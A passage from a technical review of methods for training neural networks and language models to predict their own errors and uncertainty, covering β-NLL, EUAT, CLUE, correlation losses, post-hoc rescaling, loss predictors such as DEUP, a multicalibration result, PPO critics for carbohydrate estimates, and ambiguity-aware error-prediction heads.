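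Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each example's loss by σ²ᵝ, where β is between 0 and 1. The training program treats this factor as a constant when it calculates gradients, an operation known as a stop-gradient. The gradient for the prediction becomes

(μ − y) / σ²⁻²ᵝ

Setting β = 0 gives the ordinary NLL, and β = 1 trains the prediction as squared error would. The paper recommends starting with 0.5, which reduces the ratio of 900 in the example to 30. The factor changes only how much each example counts, so the best variance is still the expected squared error.

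On the sliding object, β = 0.5 cut the root mean square error from 0.0192 to 0.0064, about the same as squared-error training (0.0068). Squared-error training was also the most accurate method, or statistically tied with the most accurate, on all 12 standard regression datasets, compared with seven for β = 0.5 and five for the NLL. The remedy therefore doesn't always recover all the lost accuracy, and it doesn't always improve σ either. In estimating distances in photographs, β = 0.5 slightly improved accuracy but gave a clearly worse likelihood than the ordinary NLL.

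Mendes and colleagues seem to have run into the same failure while testing CLUE. On New York taxi fares, their network had a mean squared error of 37.0 when trained with the NLL, compared with 18.4 when trained with squared error. The NLL-trained network's predicted variance had a correlation of 0.01 with its squared error.

Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) dispute how common the failure is. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, they trained several versions of the two-output network on molecules, photographs of faces and tables of data, and all of them predicted about equally well. They let training continue until the predictions stopped improving. They suspect that other researchers stopped when the NLL on validation data was best, before μ had finished learning. Stopping early may explain the taxi result, which came after 30 passes through the data, but it can't explain a sine wave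 that was still badly fitted after 10 million updates. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) still treats the shrinking gradient as a problem for datasets in which some values are rare.

Jordahn and colleagues found another fault in almost every network. A large network can memorise its training examples, including their noise. The training errors then approach zero, and so does the variance that minimises the loss. On new data the errors are much larger than σ, so the NLL is extremely poor. Even so, larger σ values often still tended to go with larger errors, as in the weather model, whose margins were tiny but informative.

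Another remedy, Faithful, trains μ with squared error and prevents the variance loss from changing the layers that both outputs share. *CAAL* (2026), which deals with atmospheric data, uses Faithful as a baseline. Faithful protects the prediction, but the shared layers may then lack the information needed to predict σ. The word "homemade" in a meal description, for example, might be much more useful for predicting how much the carbohydrate content varies than for predicting its average. In Jordahn and colleagues' tests on molecules, Faithful usually had a worse NLL than ordinary training.

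### Sorting predictions by error and certainty

The NLL matches σ to the error only indirectly, through an assumed normal distribution. Other methods add a term to the loss that compares uncertainty with error directly. *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization* (Kose, Krishnan and colleagues, 2022) does this for models that predict where nearby vehicles will go over the next five seconds. It measures error as the average distance between the predicted and actual positions, and certainty, c, as the log-likelihood of the predicted path, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

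A threshold on each measure sorts a batch of predictions into four cells:

| | Certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Low error** | n_LC | n_LU |
| **High error** | n_HC | n_HU |

Certainty and error agree in two of the cells, n_LC and n_HU. The extra loss is

L_EaUC = −ln [ (n_LC + n_HU) / (n_LC + n_LU + n_HC + n_HU) ]

which is zero when every prediction is in one of those two. Plain counts can't train a network, because a tiny change in a prediction usually leaves every count the same. Each prediction therefore adds a graded amount to its cell instead of 1. With d for the distance error, the sums are

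n_LC = Σ (1 − tanh d) c

n_LU = Σ (1 − tanh d)(1 − c)

n_HC = Σ tanh(d) c

n_HU = Σ tanh(d)(1 − c)

where tanh squeezes the error into the range from 0 to 1. The full training loss is the NLL plus L_EaUC times a weight, also called β but unrelated to the one in β-NLL.

The two thresholds and the weight of the extra term are hyperparameters, which the researcher has to choose. Kose and colleagues first train for a few passes without the extra term, look at the typical errors and likelihoods, and search for suitable thresholds. They make the weight large enough for the extra term to be at least half the size of the main loss. For the vehicle models, they set the error threshold to 0.8 (after halving all errors), the certainty threshold to 0.6 and the weight to 200.

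In tests of two models on a dataset of 600,000 traffic scenes, the Pearson correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.482 to 0.565 in the first model, a relative gain of 17.22%, and to 0.573 in the second, a relative gain of 19.13%. Both absolute gains were less than 0.1. In the first model, the AUROC for telling errors above 1.6 from smaller ones rose from 0.763 to 0.813.

These results depend on a fourth setting, which triples the weight of n_LC. Without it, the first model's distance error rose by 27%, from 1.481 to 1.880, and the second's rose by 15%. Kose and colleagues describe these errors as "slightly higher". With the setting, both models became a little more accurate than before.

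Judging from the formula, the reason may be that the extra term favours a larger error for every uncertain prediction. If the prediction has a high error, increasing the error further raises n_HU, and if it has a low error, increasing the error reduces n_LU. Both changes lower the loss. Tripling n_LC weakens this effect but doesn't remove it.

The method also can't produce a margin of error, though it can help separate good predictions from bad ones. It puts an error just over the threshold in the same cell as one ten times larger, and c is a rescaled likelihood with no units.

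### Pushing right and wrong answers apart

A classifier's answer is either right or wrong, so classification needs no error threshold. Mendes, Romano and Garlan measure uncertainty by entropy in *Error-Driven Uncertainty Aware Training* (EUAT). Entropy is low when a classifier gives nearly all the probability to one class and high when it spreads the probability out. EUAT adds the entropy to the usual logarithmic loss for training images that the network classifies correctly and subtracts the entropy for images that the network gets wrong. Training therefore lowers uncertainty about right answers and raises it about wrong ones.

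The method first trains the network normally. It then sorts the training images by whether the network classifies them correctly, fills each batch with equal numbers of right and wrong cases, and sorts again after every pass through the data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.546 with ordinary training to 0.655. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, it rose from 0.546 to 0.711. The gains were smaller on two easier datasets, where the networks made fewer mistakes. A network that classified every training image correctly would have no wrong answers to learn from.

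EUAT pushes entropy up or down without a target value, so it doesn't necessarily improve calibration. On CIFAR-100, EUAT lowered the ECE from 0.235 to 0.162, but another training method reached 0.114. For networks trained on images altered to fool them and tested on normal ones, EUAT raised the ECE from 0.011 to 0.031 on one dataset and from 0.009 to 0.030 on another.

In another experiment, classifiers judged whether an image contains a cat. Reversing the most uncertain answers of the classifier trained with EUAT reduced its error rate from 15.2% to 13.9%. With ordinary training, the same procedure raised the error rate from 15.2% to 22.1%. EUAT was clearly better at finding wrong answers, but the drop in errors also shows that its probabilities were badly calibrated. With two possible answers, the chosen one has a stated probability of at least 50%, so if the probabilities were well calibrated,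 reversing answers could not reduce the expected number of errors.

### Penalising the gap between loss and uncertainty

The same three researchers later gave uncertainty a target value. CLUE adds a penalty for the squared gap between the ordinary loss ℓ and the uncertainty u:

L = αℓ + (1 − α)(ℓ − u)²

where α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between accuracy and calibration. For numerical predictions, ℓ is the squared error and u is a variance. The network has no separate output for the variance. It makes each prediction 20 times with different randomly chosen units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout, and u is the variance of the 20 results.

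Mendes and colleagues compared CLUE with squared-error training, using dropout for both:

| Dataset | Correlation, squared error | Correlation, CLUE | ENCE, squared error | ENCE, CLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi fares | 0.22 | 0.39 | 3.66 | 0.82 |
| Song release years | 0.10 | 0.10 | 7.54 | 0.96 |
| Boston house prices | 0.56 | 0.57 | 1.63 | 0.68 |

The correlations are between variance and squared error. CLUE improved the size of the uncertainty on all three datasets, but the correlation clearly improved only for taxi fares. The difference of 0.01 for house prices is too small to be meaningful, since CLUE's result ranged from 0.45 to 0.60 depending on the number of dropout runs.

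Even the improved error estimates are poor, since an ENCE of 0.82 means an average gap of 82% between predicted and actual error sizes. No comparison method simply multiplied σ by a constant, so it is unclear how much of the improvement required special training. CLUE was more accurate than squared-error training on taxi fares and songs, but slightly less accurate on house prices. Each pass through the taxi-fare data took 3.6 times as long with CLUE.

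Mendes and colleagues fine-tuned T5, an older language model that turns one text into another, to summarise news articles and translate from English to French. Here u is the entropy of the model's token probabilities, from a single run. They calculated seven existing uncertainty scores from each model's outputs and measured how well each score identified poor outputs. Their measure was the prediction rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score ranks the outputs no better than random and 1 if it ranks them perfectly.

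CLUE improved the ratio for all seven scores, by about 7% on average for summaries and 17% for translations. For summaries, the best score's ratio rose only from 0.071 to 0.077, so its ranking was still close to random. For translations, the ratio for one of the better scores, based on the probability of the whole output, rose from 0.262 to 0.304. The translations also became about 17% better by BLEU, a measure of overlap with a reference translation, so the scores ranked different sets of mistakes for the two models.

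CLUE's loss has a potential flaw, which shows up in its derivative with respect to ℓ:

dL/dℓ = α + 2(1 − α)(ℓ − u)

Suppose a good prediction has too much uncertainty, with ℓ = 0.1 and u = 0.5, and α is 0.2. The derivative with respect to ℓ is 0.2 + 1.6 × (−0.4) = −0.44. Because it is negative, a training step can reduce the total loss by making the prediction worse. If u stayed at 0.5, the best value of ℓ would be 0.375, almost four times its current value. In practice, training would also lower u towards ℓ, as intended, because the derivative with respect to u is 0.64. But both derivatives affect the same network, and nothing guarantees that only the uncertainty will change.

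A stop-gradient on ℓ inside the squared term would fix this. The program would then treat the current error as a fixed target for u, and the derivative with respect to ℓ would always be α, which is positive. CLUE's published formula contains no stop-gradient, and Mendes and colleagues describe the loss as optimising error and calibration jointly. They train the network with the ordinary loss before adding the penalty, which may limit the damage. Average errors did not rise much in their tests, so the flaw probably had little overall effect, but some good predictions could have got worse without raising the average much.

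The loss can compare σ with |e|, which are both in grams, or σ² with e². Comparing σ with |e| makes σ too small, because the value that minimises the average of (|e| − σ)² is the average of |e|, which for normal errors is only 0.8 times the correct σ. Seitzer and colleagues tried this loss and found that it underestimated the variance and made training unstable. Comparing σ² with e² avoids the bias, but a few very large errors can then dominate the loss, because an error ten times larger produces a squared gap up to 10,000 times larger. The NLL is less sensitive to large errors because it measures the gap relative to the current variance.

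### Using correlation as the loss

If researchers judge uncertainty by its correlation with error, they can also train on that correlation. Nguyen, Doan and colleagues (2025), in *Are you SURE?*, use the loss

1 − r(σ², e²)

where r is the Pearson correlation over a batch of examples. It needs no assumption about the shape of the errors.

The loss also does not constrain the size of σ. For the five meals in the previous section, the variances are 4, 16, 36, 64 and 100 g², the squared errors are 1, 25, 9, 81 and 49 g², and r is 0.71, so the loss is 0.29. Multiplying every variance by 100 makes σ run from 20 to 100 g, but the loss is still 0.29. Adding 1,000 g² to every variance instead also leaves the loss at 0.29, even though the five σ values are then far too large and almost the same, between 31.7 and 33.2 g.

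Splitting up the average squared gap shows what is missing. Let m_u and s_u be the mean and standard deviation of the predicted variances, and m_e and s_e those of the squared errors. Then

average of (σ² − e²)² = (m_u − m_e)² + (s_u − s_e)² + 2 s_u s_e (1 − r)

Only the last term depends on the correlation. The other two compare the average level and the amount of variation, and a pure correlation loss contains neither. Nguyen and colleagues prove the related result that their loss is approximately half the average squared gap between the two sets of numbers after both are shifted and scaled to the same mean and standard deviation.

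They think this freedom is an advantage because uncertainty should express confidence without having to match the size of the error. That is defensible if the uncertainty is used only to rank predictions, but it doesn't work for a margin of error. Their plots also show that the predicted uncertainty tends to be too high, which the loss doesn't prevent.

The correlation loss doesn't depend only on ranking either. As *Beyond Prediction-Set Size* (2026) points out, a transformation that preserves the order of the uncertainties can still change their Pearson correlation with error. Part of a gain in correlation may therefore come from changing the spacing between the uncertainties without changing their order.

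Nguyen and colleagues tested the loss on models that combine several kinds of input, such as video and motion sensors, and fill in any that are missing. For the filled-in data on an action-recognition task, the correlation between uncertainty and error was 0.84 to 0.88, while the alternatives, including the NLL, dropout and groups of networks, reached at most 0.25. A high correlation is easier to reach on filled-in data because the error combines many numbers, so chance variation partly averages out. The gain was small for the final answers, which are closer to what a user would check. With all inputs present, the correlation for these answers was 0.57, against 0.51 for dropout.

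### An uncertainty map for brain tumours

A correlation term can be combined with one that fixes the size. Zhou (2025), in *Enhancing Neuro-Oncology Through Self-Assessing Deep Learning Models*, a project by a school student, did this for a network that marks tumours in brain scans. An extra output gives each voxel, or small cube of the scan, an uncertainty U. Its target, E, is a map of the network's mistakes, with 1 for a wrongly labelled voxel and 0 for a correct one, averaged over blocks of 3 × 3 × 3 voxels. The training loss is

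segmentation loss + 0.1 × RMSD + 0.01 × correlation term

where RMSD is the root mean square difference between U and E.

The model that marks only tumours reached a correlation of 0.634 and an RMSD of 0.032. A second model, which also labels healthy brain regions, reached 0.750 and 0.047. Adding the uncertainty output hardly changed segmentation quality. Here training can't improve the match between uncertainty and error by making labels wrong, as it could under CLUE's formula, because the uncertainty output receives its own gradients and the map of mistakes is a fixed target.

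These correlations are much higher than those in *An Empirical Study on Variance-based MC Dropout Uncertainty-Error Correlation* (2025), but the two studies calculated correlation differently, so their results are only roughly comparable. The 2025 study tested dropout on 2D images of brain tumours. It found correlations of 0.30 to 0.37 overall and close to zero at the tumour's edge, where Zhou's model makes most of its mistakes.

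The correlation term's contribution is also unclear. The published formula adds the correlation, so minimising it would drive the correlation down. Either the formula contains a misprint or the term was too weak to matter. Zhou did not test the model without the term. By the decomposition above, the squared difference already includes the correlation, and may well have accounted for most of the effect. Both terms also cover only voxels inside the true tumour, so the reported figures don't cover healthy tissue that the network wrongly marked as cancer.

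### Rescaling σ after training

The simplest way to correct the size of σ is to leave the network alone and multiply all its σ values by one number, k. The value of k that minimises the NLL on a separate set of examples is given by

k² = average of e²/σ²

For the five meals the average is 0.76, so k is 0.87. If a network had given σ values half as large, the average would be 3.05 and k would be 1.75, and the rescaled values would be the same. The weather model's e/σ had a standard deviation of about 8.7, so its margins needed to be roughly nine times wider, and multiplying them all by one constant would have corrected their average size.

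The separate examples are essential because errors on memorised training data are too small. In Jordahn and colleagues' experiments, one such factor alone made networks with useless margins competitive. They also tried isotonic regression, which replaces the single factor with a flexible curve that never decreases, but it added little. It should help more when small σ values are too small and large ones too large, as in most of the chemical models that Rasmussen and colleagues studied, because no single factor can correct both.

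Rescaling can't change which predictions have the largest σ. In *Multi-head committees enable direct uncertainty prediction for atomistic foundation models* (2025), Beck, Simko and colleagues attached eight outputs to one network that predicts energies and forces in molecules, and used the disagreement among the outputs as σ. The scaling factor they needed depended on how they had divided the training data among the outputs. On a set of ten organic molecules, the correlation between σ and the error in energy was only 0.29 to 0.37, and rescaling doesn't change a correlation. When they added outputs to a large pre-trained model, a few predictions had large errors but a small σ, probably because all eight outputs had learned the same mistake. A factor large enough to correct those cases would make every other σ far too large.

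To change the order, Jordahn and colleagues keep the trained network fixed and train a new variance output on held-out examples. This output has one linear function for each layer of the network, and they average the distributions these functions predict. On most molecular properties, this method matched or beat networks that had learned μ and σ together, even after rescaling. For one of the properties, 200 held-out examples were enough. The method did worse than β-NLL on Californian house prices.

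A correction learned from held-out examples also applies only to data similar to those examples. When Passos removed most of the weather model's input points, σ lost most or all of its correlation with the error, and multiplying σ by a constant would not have restored the correlation.

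## Training a model to predict its own loss

Jordahn and colleagues kept a trained network fixed and fitted a new variance output to its errors on held-out examples. Their approach is close to a more general method called loss prediction, in which one model makes predictions and a second model, or an extra output of the first, learns to predict the loss on each one. Researchers train the loss predictor by running the first model on examples with known answers, recording the loss on each, and fitting the predictor to those losses by ordinary regression.

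If this regression minimises squared error, the loss predictor's output tends towards the average loss on similar inputs. When the original model's loss is squared error, that average is a variance. When it is absolute error, the average is the expected size of the error in grams. When the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the average is the probability of a mistake. These results don't depend on how the errors are distributed.

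### Ranking examples by predicted loss

Yoo and Kweon (2019), in *Learning Loss for Active Learning*, attached a small module to several layers of an image-recognition network and trained both together, so that the module learned to predict the network's loss. They used these predictions for active learning, in which people save work by labelling only the examples that seem most useful for training. They chose the images with the highest predicted loss.

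Plain squared-error regression failed. The network's losses shrank as it learned, and the module mostly followed the falling average instead of learning which images were harder than others. Yoo and Kweon therefore compared images in pairs. If image i has a larger true loss than image j, and the module predicts losses of m_i and m_j, the module's own loss is

max(0, 1 − (m_i − m_j))

Predictions of 2.5 and 1.2 are in the right order and more than 1 apart, so the loss is zero. Predictions of 1.5 and 1.2 are only 0.3 apart, so the loss is 0.7. Adding 100 to every prediction doesn't change the loss, so the module learns to rank examples by their loss but not how large each loss is, much like a network trained on correlation.

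The module put 91% of test pairs in the right order for classifying small photographs, about 75% for locating body joints and 70% for detecting objects. Random guessing would get 50%. For body joints, the predicted loss had a correlation of 0.68 with the actual loss, compared with 0.45 for entropy. The benefit for active learning was smaller. After the last round of labelling, the photograph classifier was 91.0% accurate when images were selected using the module, 90.6% using entropy and 87.6% at random.

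### Separating noise from ignorance

Yoo and Kweon's module learned from losses on training images, which tend to be smaller than losses on new ones. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses only errors on examples the main model has not trained on. It also tries to isolate the part of the error that more data or a better model could remove.

DEUP, short for direct epistemic uncertainty prediction, trains an error predictor to predict the total expected error, then subtracts an estimate of the noise. For squared error, this leaves the squared distance between the prediction and the true average. Suppose the error predictor expects a squared error of 100 g² for a canteen dish, and three servings contain 40, 46 and 52 g of carbohydrate. Subtracting the variance between servings, 36 g², leaves 64 g², so the model's estimate of the dish's average is probably about 8 g off. Better training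 might correct that error.

The noise estimate can come from such repeated measurements or from the known precision of a laboratory instrument. Without either, as in their drug and image experiments, Lahlou and colleagues set the noise to zero and treat the whole predicted error as an upper limit on ignorance. They also used zero in their optimisation experiments, which had no noise. These results therefore test the error predictor but not the step of subtracting the noise. Subtracting it makes sense for deciding which data to collect, but someone deciding which estimates to check needs the total error, since errors due to noise are just as harmful as those due to ignorance.

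A common alternative is to train several networks and use their disagreement to estimate uncertainty. Lahlou and colleagues object that disagreement is small when all the networks make the same mistake, as probably happened with the eight-output molecular model in the previous section. An error predictor can detect a shared mistake because it learns from the true answers.

*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) measured how much this matters when language models predict the next token. It split the avoidable loss into a part that shrinks when several models pool their predictions and a part that remains because the models share it. In the public model families studied, a tenfold increase in model size reduced the first part to about 63% to 76% of its original size and the shared part to 47% to 58%. Disagreement therefore captures a growing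 share of the avoidable loss in larger models, which weakens the case against it. This applies to models trained separately, since copies that split off late in training disagreed much less.

Lahlou and colleagues trained an image classifier on ten kinds of object and tested it on images of those objects and on photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. To get suitable errors for training DEUP, they repeatedly trained without some of the ten classes and recorded the errors on those classes. DEUP's predicted uncertainty had a rank correlation of 0.426 with the actual loss, against 0.381 for a group of networks and 0.287 for dropout. DEUP and the group of networks were equally good at telling the house numbers from the familiar images, each with an AUROC of 0.933. In a test on combinations of cancer drugs, the group of networks consistently gave uncertainties that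 were too small, while DEUP's were roughly the right size.

### The loss that a probability already implies

The probabilities a classifier gives already imply how large its loss should be. In *When does a predictor know its own loss?*, Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues (2025) worked out when a separate loss predictor can estimate the loss more accurately than those probabilities do.

Take a yes-or-no question, such as whether a meal contains more than 40 g of carbohydrate, and let p be the classifier's probability of yes. With the squared loss, the loss is (1 − p)² if the answer is yes and p² if it is no. If p is the true probability, the expected loss is p(1 − p), as with the Brier score. For p = 0.7 the implied loss is 0.21. Now suppose the true probability is 0.5. The loss is then 0.09 half the time and 0.49 the other half, so the real expected loss is 0.29. In general, if the true probability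 is q,

expected loss = p(1 − p) + (q − p)(1 − 2p)

and the second term is the amount by which the implied loss is wrong. Here it is (−0.2) × (−0.4) = 0.08.

Such a mistake can occur even if the classifier is calibrated overall. Suppose it gives 0.7 to every meal in a set that is half soups and half sandwiches:

| | Classifier's probability | True probability | Implied loss | Real expected loss |
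|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Sandwiches | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| All meals | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 |

A loss predictor that is given only the probability can do no better than to predict a loss of 0.21. If it is also given the kind of meal, it can learn to predict 0.29 for soups and 0.13 for sandwiches. But anyone who knows these losses could also correct the classifier by changing its probability to 0.5 for soups and 0.9 for sandwiches.

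The theorem makes this link general. A classifier is multicalibrated if its probabilities are right on average not only overall but within every group in some large collection, such as all the groups that a simple rule can pick out. Let A be the advantage of the best available loss predictor, meaning how much lower its mean squared error is than that of the implied loss, and let M be the classifier's multicalibration error. M is the largest average value of (y − p) × c, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no, and c is a weight that the loss predictors determine. Then

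A/2 ≤ M ≤ √A′

where A′ is the best advantage in a slightly larger set of loss predictors, which also includes blends with the implied loss. In the example, with one loss predictor that outputs 0.29 and 0.13, A and A′ are both 0.08² = 0.0064, and M is also 0.0064, between the limits of 0.0032 and 0.08. The limits are far apart, but if either the advantage or the multicalibration error is zero throughout, so is the other. A loss predictor can therefore beat the implied loss only if the classifier is miscalibrated on some group that the loss predictor can identify.

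This is awkward for networks with one output for the prediction and another for the loss. If, at the end of training, the loss output is much more accurate than the implied loss, the prediction output still has correctable errors. But Gollakota and colleagues think the loss output may help during training by revealing groups on which the predictions are wrong.

### Blind spots and outside information

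The factor (1 − 2p) is zero at p = 0.5. A classifier that gives 0.5 has a squared loss of exactly 0.25 whether the answer is yes or no, so its implied loss is always right, even if the true probability is 0.9 and the classifier is badly miscalibrated. Loss prediction therefore cannot reveal miscalibration at 0.5, and reveals little of it nearby. Gollakota and colleagues suggest using several proper losses that miss miscalibration at different probabilities.

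How much a loss predictor can find also depends on the information it may use:

| Information available | What beating the implied loss reveals |
|---|---|
| Only the classifier's probability | Ordinary miscalibration |
| The probability and the input | Miscalibration on a group that the input identifies |
| Also the classifier's internal values | Miscalibration on a group that those values identify |
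| Also information from outside | Miscalibration on a group that the classifier may have been unable to recognise |

A powerful enough loss predictor could calculate anything in the model's internal values from the input, so access to those values mainly helps a simple predictor. Information from outside the input can help even a powerful one. Gollakota and colleagues give the example of a hospital that uses an X-ray classifier developed elsewhere and also has doctors' observations and patients' medical histories. Even if the classifier makes the best possible use of the X-rays, these extra records may show that it does worse for certain patients. In that case, a successful loss predictor does not mean that the developers trained the classifier badly. For meals, a recipe could provide this kind of extra information.

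Experiments by Gollakota and colleagues fit the theorem. They trained six kinds of classifier on two datasets, about credit-card defaults and bank marketing, and four kinds of loss predictor for each classifier. The loss predictors improved most on the implied loss for the classifiers with the largest worst-case calibration error across 13 or 15 groups of customers. For logistic regression, random forests and neural networks, which were well calibrated, the improvement was negligible even within single groups.

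The theorem covers binary classification, although Gollakota and colleagues expect many of the results to hold with more than two classes. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) applies the link to the 0–1 loss and to classifiers that can decline to answer.

The argument does not apply directly to predicted numbers. In a yes-or-no question, p determines both the prediction and its expected loss, so better knowledge of the loss also improves the prediction. But the expected error of a 50 g estimate can't be worked out from the estimate alone. A loss predictor might learn that estimates for soups are usually 15 g off without learning whether they are too high or too low. Such a predictor would be useful even if nobody could improve the estimates.

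### A critic that learns to expect errors

Language models that estimate carbohydrates usually give only a number. Dhaliwal and colleagues found a loss predictor for these models in proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an existing reinforcement learning method that trains with two models. The actor writes the answers, and the critic estimates the reward each answer will receive.

Training usually uses the critic to judge whether an answer turned out better than expected. Suppose the reward is minus the error in grams, and the critic predicts −12. If the answer is 5 g off, the reward is −5, which is 7 higher than predicted, so training makes that answer's tokens more likely. If the answer is 20 g off, the reward is 8 lower than predicted, and its tokens become less likely. PPO also limits how much each update can change the actor. The critic is trained to minimise the squared difference between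 its prediction and the actual reward.

This is regression on a realised outcome, so if the reward depends only on the error, the critic is a loss predictor. Dhaliwal and colleagues call the method CARE-PPO, for "confidence-aligned reward for estimation". The linear reward is

−|e|

and the critic's estimate is then minus the expected absolute error. The Gaussian reward is

8 exp(−e² / (2 × 10²))

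where 10 g is a fixed tolerance and not a predicted spread. Dividing by 8 gives a score between 0 and 1:

| Absolute error (g) | 0 | 7.5 | 10 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian reward divided by 8 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |

Errors of 30 g and 60 g both receive almost nothing, so training barely pushes the Gaussian critic to distinguish them, but it does push the linear critic to do so.

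The Gaussian score looks like a probability but isn't one. If the errors on a certain kind of meal are normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation s, the average score is

1 / √(1 + s²/100)

which is 0.71 for s = 10 g. Only about 55% of such estimates would be within 7.5 g of the truth. A critic trained with the simpler reward, 1 for an estimate within 7.5 g and 0 otherwise, does estimate a probability, namely that of being within 7.5 g.

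### Results for meals and prices

Dhaliwal and colleagues trained models on 26,549 meal descriptions that GPT-4o-mini wrote from entries in a US government food database. A second task was to estimate the prices of household appliances from 16,082 Amazon listings. They compared CARE-PPO with the untrained models, supervised fine-tuning, and PPO with the right-or-wrong reward.

For confidence, they compared the critic with four signals that need no extra training. Two came from the token probabilities: the average probability of the tokens in the predicted number, and the average entropy over the whole answer. The other two were confidences that the model stated, either together with its estimate or in reply to a separate request. Dhaliwal and colleagues measured the ranking by AUSE but did not divide it by the average error, so it is in grams. For the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-3 model on the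 test meals, the results were:

| Training | Average absolute error (g) | Best AUSE without critic (g) | AUSE of critic (g) | Lowest AUSE ÷ average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.07 | 8.02 | – | 0.44 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 10.23 | 4.23 | – | 0.41 |
| PPO, right-or-wrong reward | 14.92 | 7.08 | 3.70 | 0.25 |
| CARE-PPO, linear | 11.12 | 4.89 | 2.94 | 0.26 |
| CARE-PPO, Gaussian | 11.72 | 5.13 | 3.18 | 0.27 |

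The paper's headline errors for CARE-PPO, 11.07 g and 11.50 g, are slightly lower than those in the table because they come from a prompt that also asked for a confidence. The critic's AUSE was calculated from the estimates in the table. With 8 billion parameters, the Gaussian version had a higher average error than supervised fine-tuning (10.42 g against 9.51 g), but its AUSE was 2.58 g, lower than supervised fine-tuning's best of 4.42 g.

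The critic clearly beat the other signals. For appliance prices, its AUSE was between $2.52 and $2.94 across both model sizes and all three rewards, compared with at least $7.05 for every other signal. But supervised fine-tuning usually gave the smallest errors, so a user would have to accept somewhat worse estimates to get a better indication of which ones to check.

Dhaliwal and colleagues attribute CARE-PPO's lower AUSE, compared with the right-or-wrong reward, to a closer match between reward and error. The last column of the table casts doubt on this explanation. Relative to the size of the errors, the right-or-wrong critic ranked the estimates just as well, and the same is roughly true for the larger model and for prices. This comparison is crude because the ratio also depends on how the errors are distributed, but it suggests that the graded rewards improved the estimates more than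 the critic's ranking of them.

The experiments also omit an important comparison with an ordinary loss predictor trained on the fine-tuned model's errors, as in DEUP. This might have combined the smaller errors of supervised fine-tuning with a ranking as good as the critic's. The experiments therefore show that a trained signal beats untrained ones, but not that reinforcement learning is needed to get one.

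The choice of tolerance made a surprisingly large difference to accuracy. Dhaliwal and colleagues tried five values from 8 g to 12 g with the smaller model:

| Tolerance (g) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error (g) | 15.92 | 12.13 | 11.72 | 13.89 | 12.19 |
| AUSE of critic (g) | 3.70 | 3.06 | 3.18 | 3.39 | 3.10 |

They describe the performance as relatively stable, which is fair for AUSE but not for the average error. The errors follow no clear trend, so much of the variation may come from chance differences between training runs. If so, the small difference in AUSE between the linear and Gaussian versions is little evidence that one is better than the other.

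### Other languages and other products

Dhaliwal and colleagues also took models trained on English meal descriptions and tested them on 100 descriptions in each of five other languages: Spanish, Italian, Portuguese, Tagalog and Amharic. The smaller fine-tuned model's average error rose to 30.02 g, close to the untrained model's 32.47 g. CARE-PPO's error was lower, at 23.48 g with the linear reward and 24.00 g with the Gaussian one. Its critics' AUSE was 7.14 g and 6.17 g respectively, against 13.27 g for the best signal from the fine-tuned model. With the linear reward, the entropy of the same model's answers came much closer to the critic, at 8.62 g.

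When models trained on appliances estimated the prices of electronics, the smaller model's critics had an AUSE between $3.61 and $4.31. The fine-tuned model's best signal had an AUSE of $12.71, although that model had the lowest average error, at $17.56. The critics' ranking therefore remained fairly accurate under both changes, unlike the weather model's ranking when input data were missing.

Supervised fine-tuning also made the smaller model more likely to treat requests that had nothing to do with food as meals. It did so for 73% of 500 such requests, compared with 33% for the untrained model, 29.2% for the linear version of CARE-PPO and 7.6% for the Gaussian version. When asked for a limerick about a fan of the video game Zelda, the fine-tuned model replied that the limerick contained 23.53 g of carbohydrate. Dhaliwal and colleagues suspect that the linear reward encouraged such answers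 because it gave −500 for any reply without a number.

Running the critic adds only 2.4% to the time per answer, because it processes the finished text once instead of generating it token by token. But the critic is a separate model, started from the same Qwen-3 model as the actor, so it needs considerable extra memory. The actor's answer also doesn't include the critic's score, so an app would have to run the critic and display the score. This is impossible with a commercial model that customers can reach only through its text output.

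The evidence covers two tasks and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Dhaliwal and colleagues chose the critic checkpoint with the best AUSE, which gave the critic an advantage over the untrained signals. The linear critic's output should be an expected error in grams, but they report no test of whether estimates with an expected error of 12 g miss by 12 g on average.

### Ambiguous questions

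An error-prediction head is a small network that estimates the probability that a language model's answer to a factual question is wrong. Its input is often one or more uncertainty scores, such as semantic entropy. To calculate semantic entropy, a program samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and measures how evenly the answers are spread over the groups.

Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) show in *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* that ambiguous questions can mislead a head trained to predict errors. "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" has at least two acceptable answers: 256 levels in total, or 21 before the difficulty stops rising. A model that switches between them has high semantic entropy, although either answer would count as correct. For this question, a head that used only semantic entropy predicted a 73.8%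 probability of error.

Staliūnaitė and colleagues therefore trained another small model to estimate whether a question is ambiguous. In one version of their method, the result determines how much weight to give to each of two heads, one for ambiguous questions and one for clear ones. They measured success by the prediction rejection ratio, where higher is better. The figures below are for Qwen3-14B on AmbigQA, a set with many ambiguous questions, and TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions:

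| Input to the heads | Questions | No ambiguity information | Ambiguity labels | Estimated ambiguity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | AmbigQA | 0.421 | 0.471 | 0.513 |
| Semantic entropy | TriviaQA | 0.641 | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| All six uncertainty scores | AmbigQA | 0.555 | 0.575 | 0.571 |
| All six uncertainty scores | TriviaQA | 0.787 | 0.788 | 0.795 |

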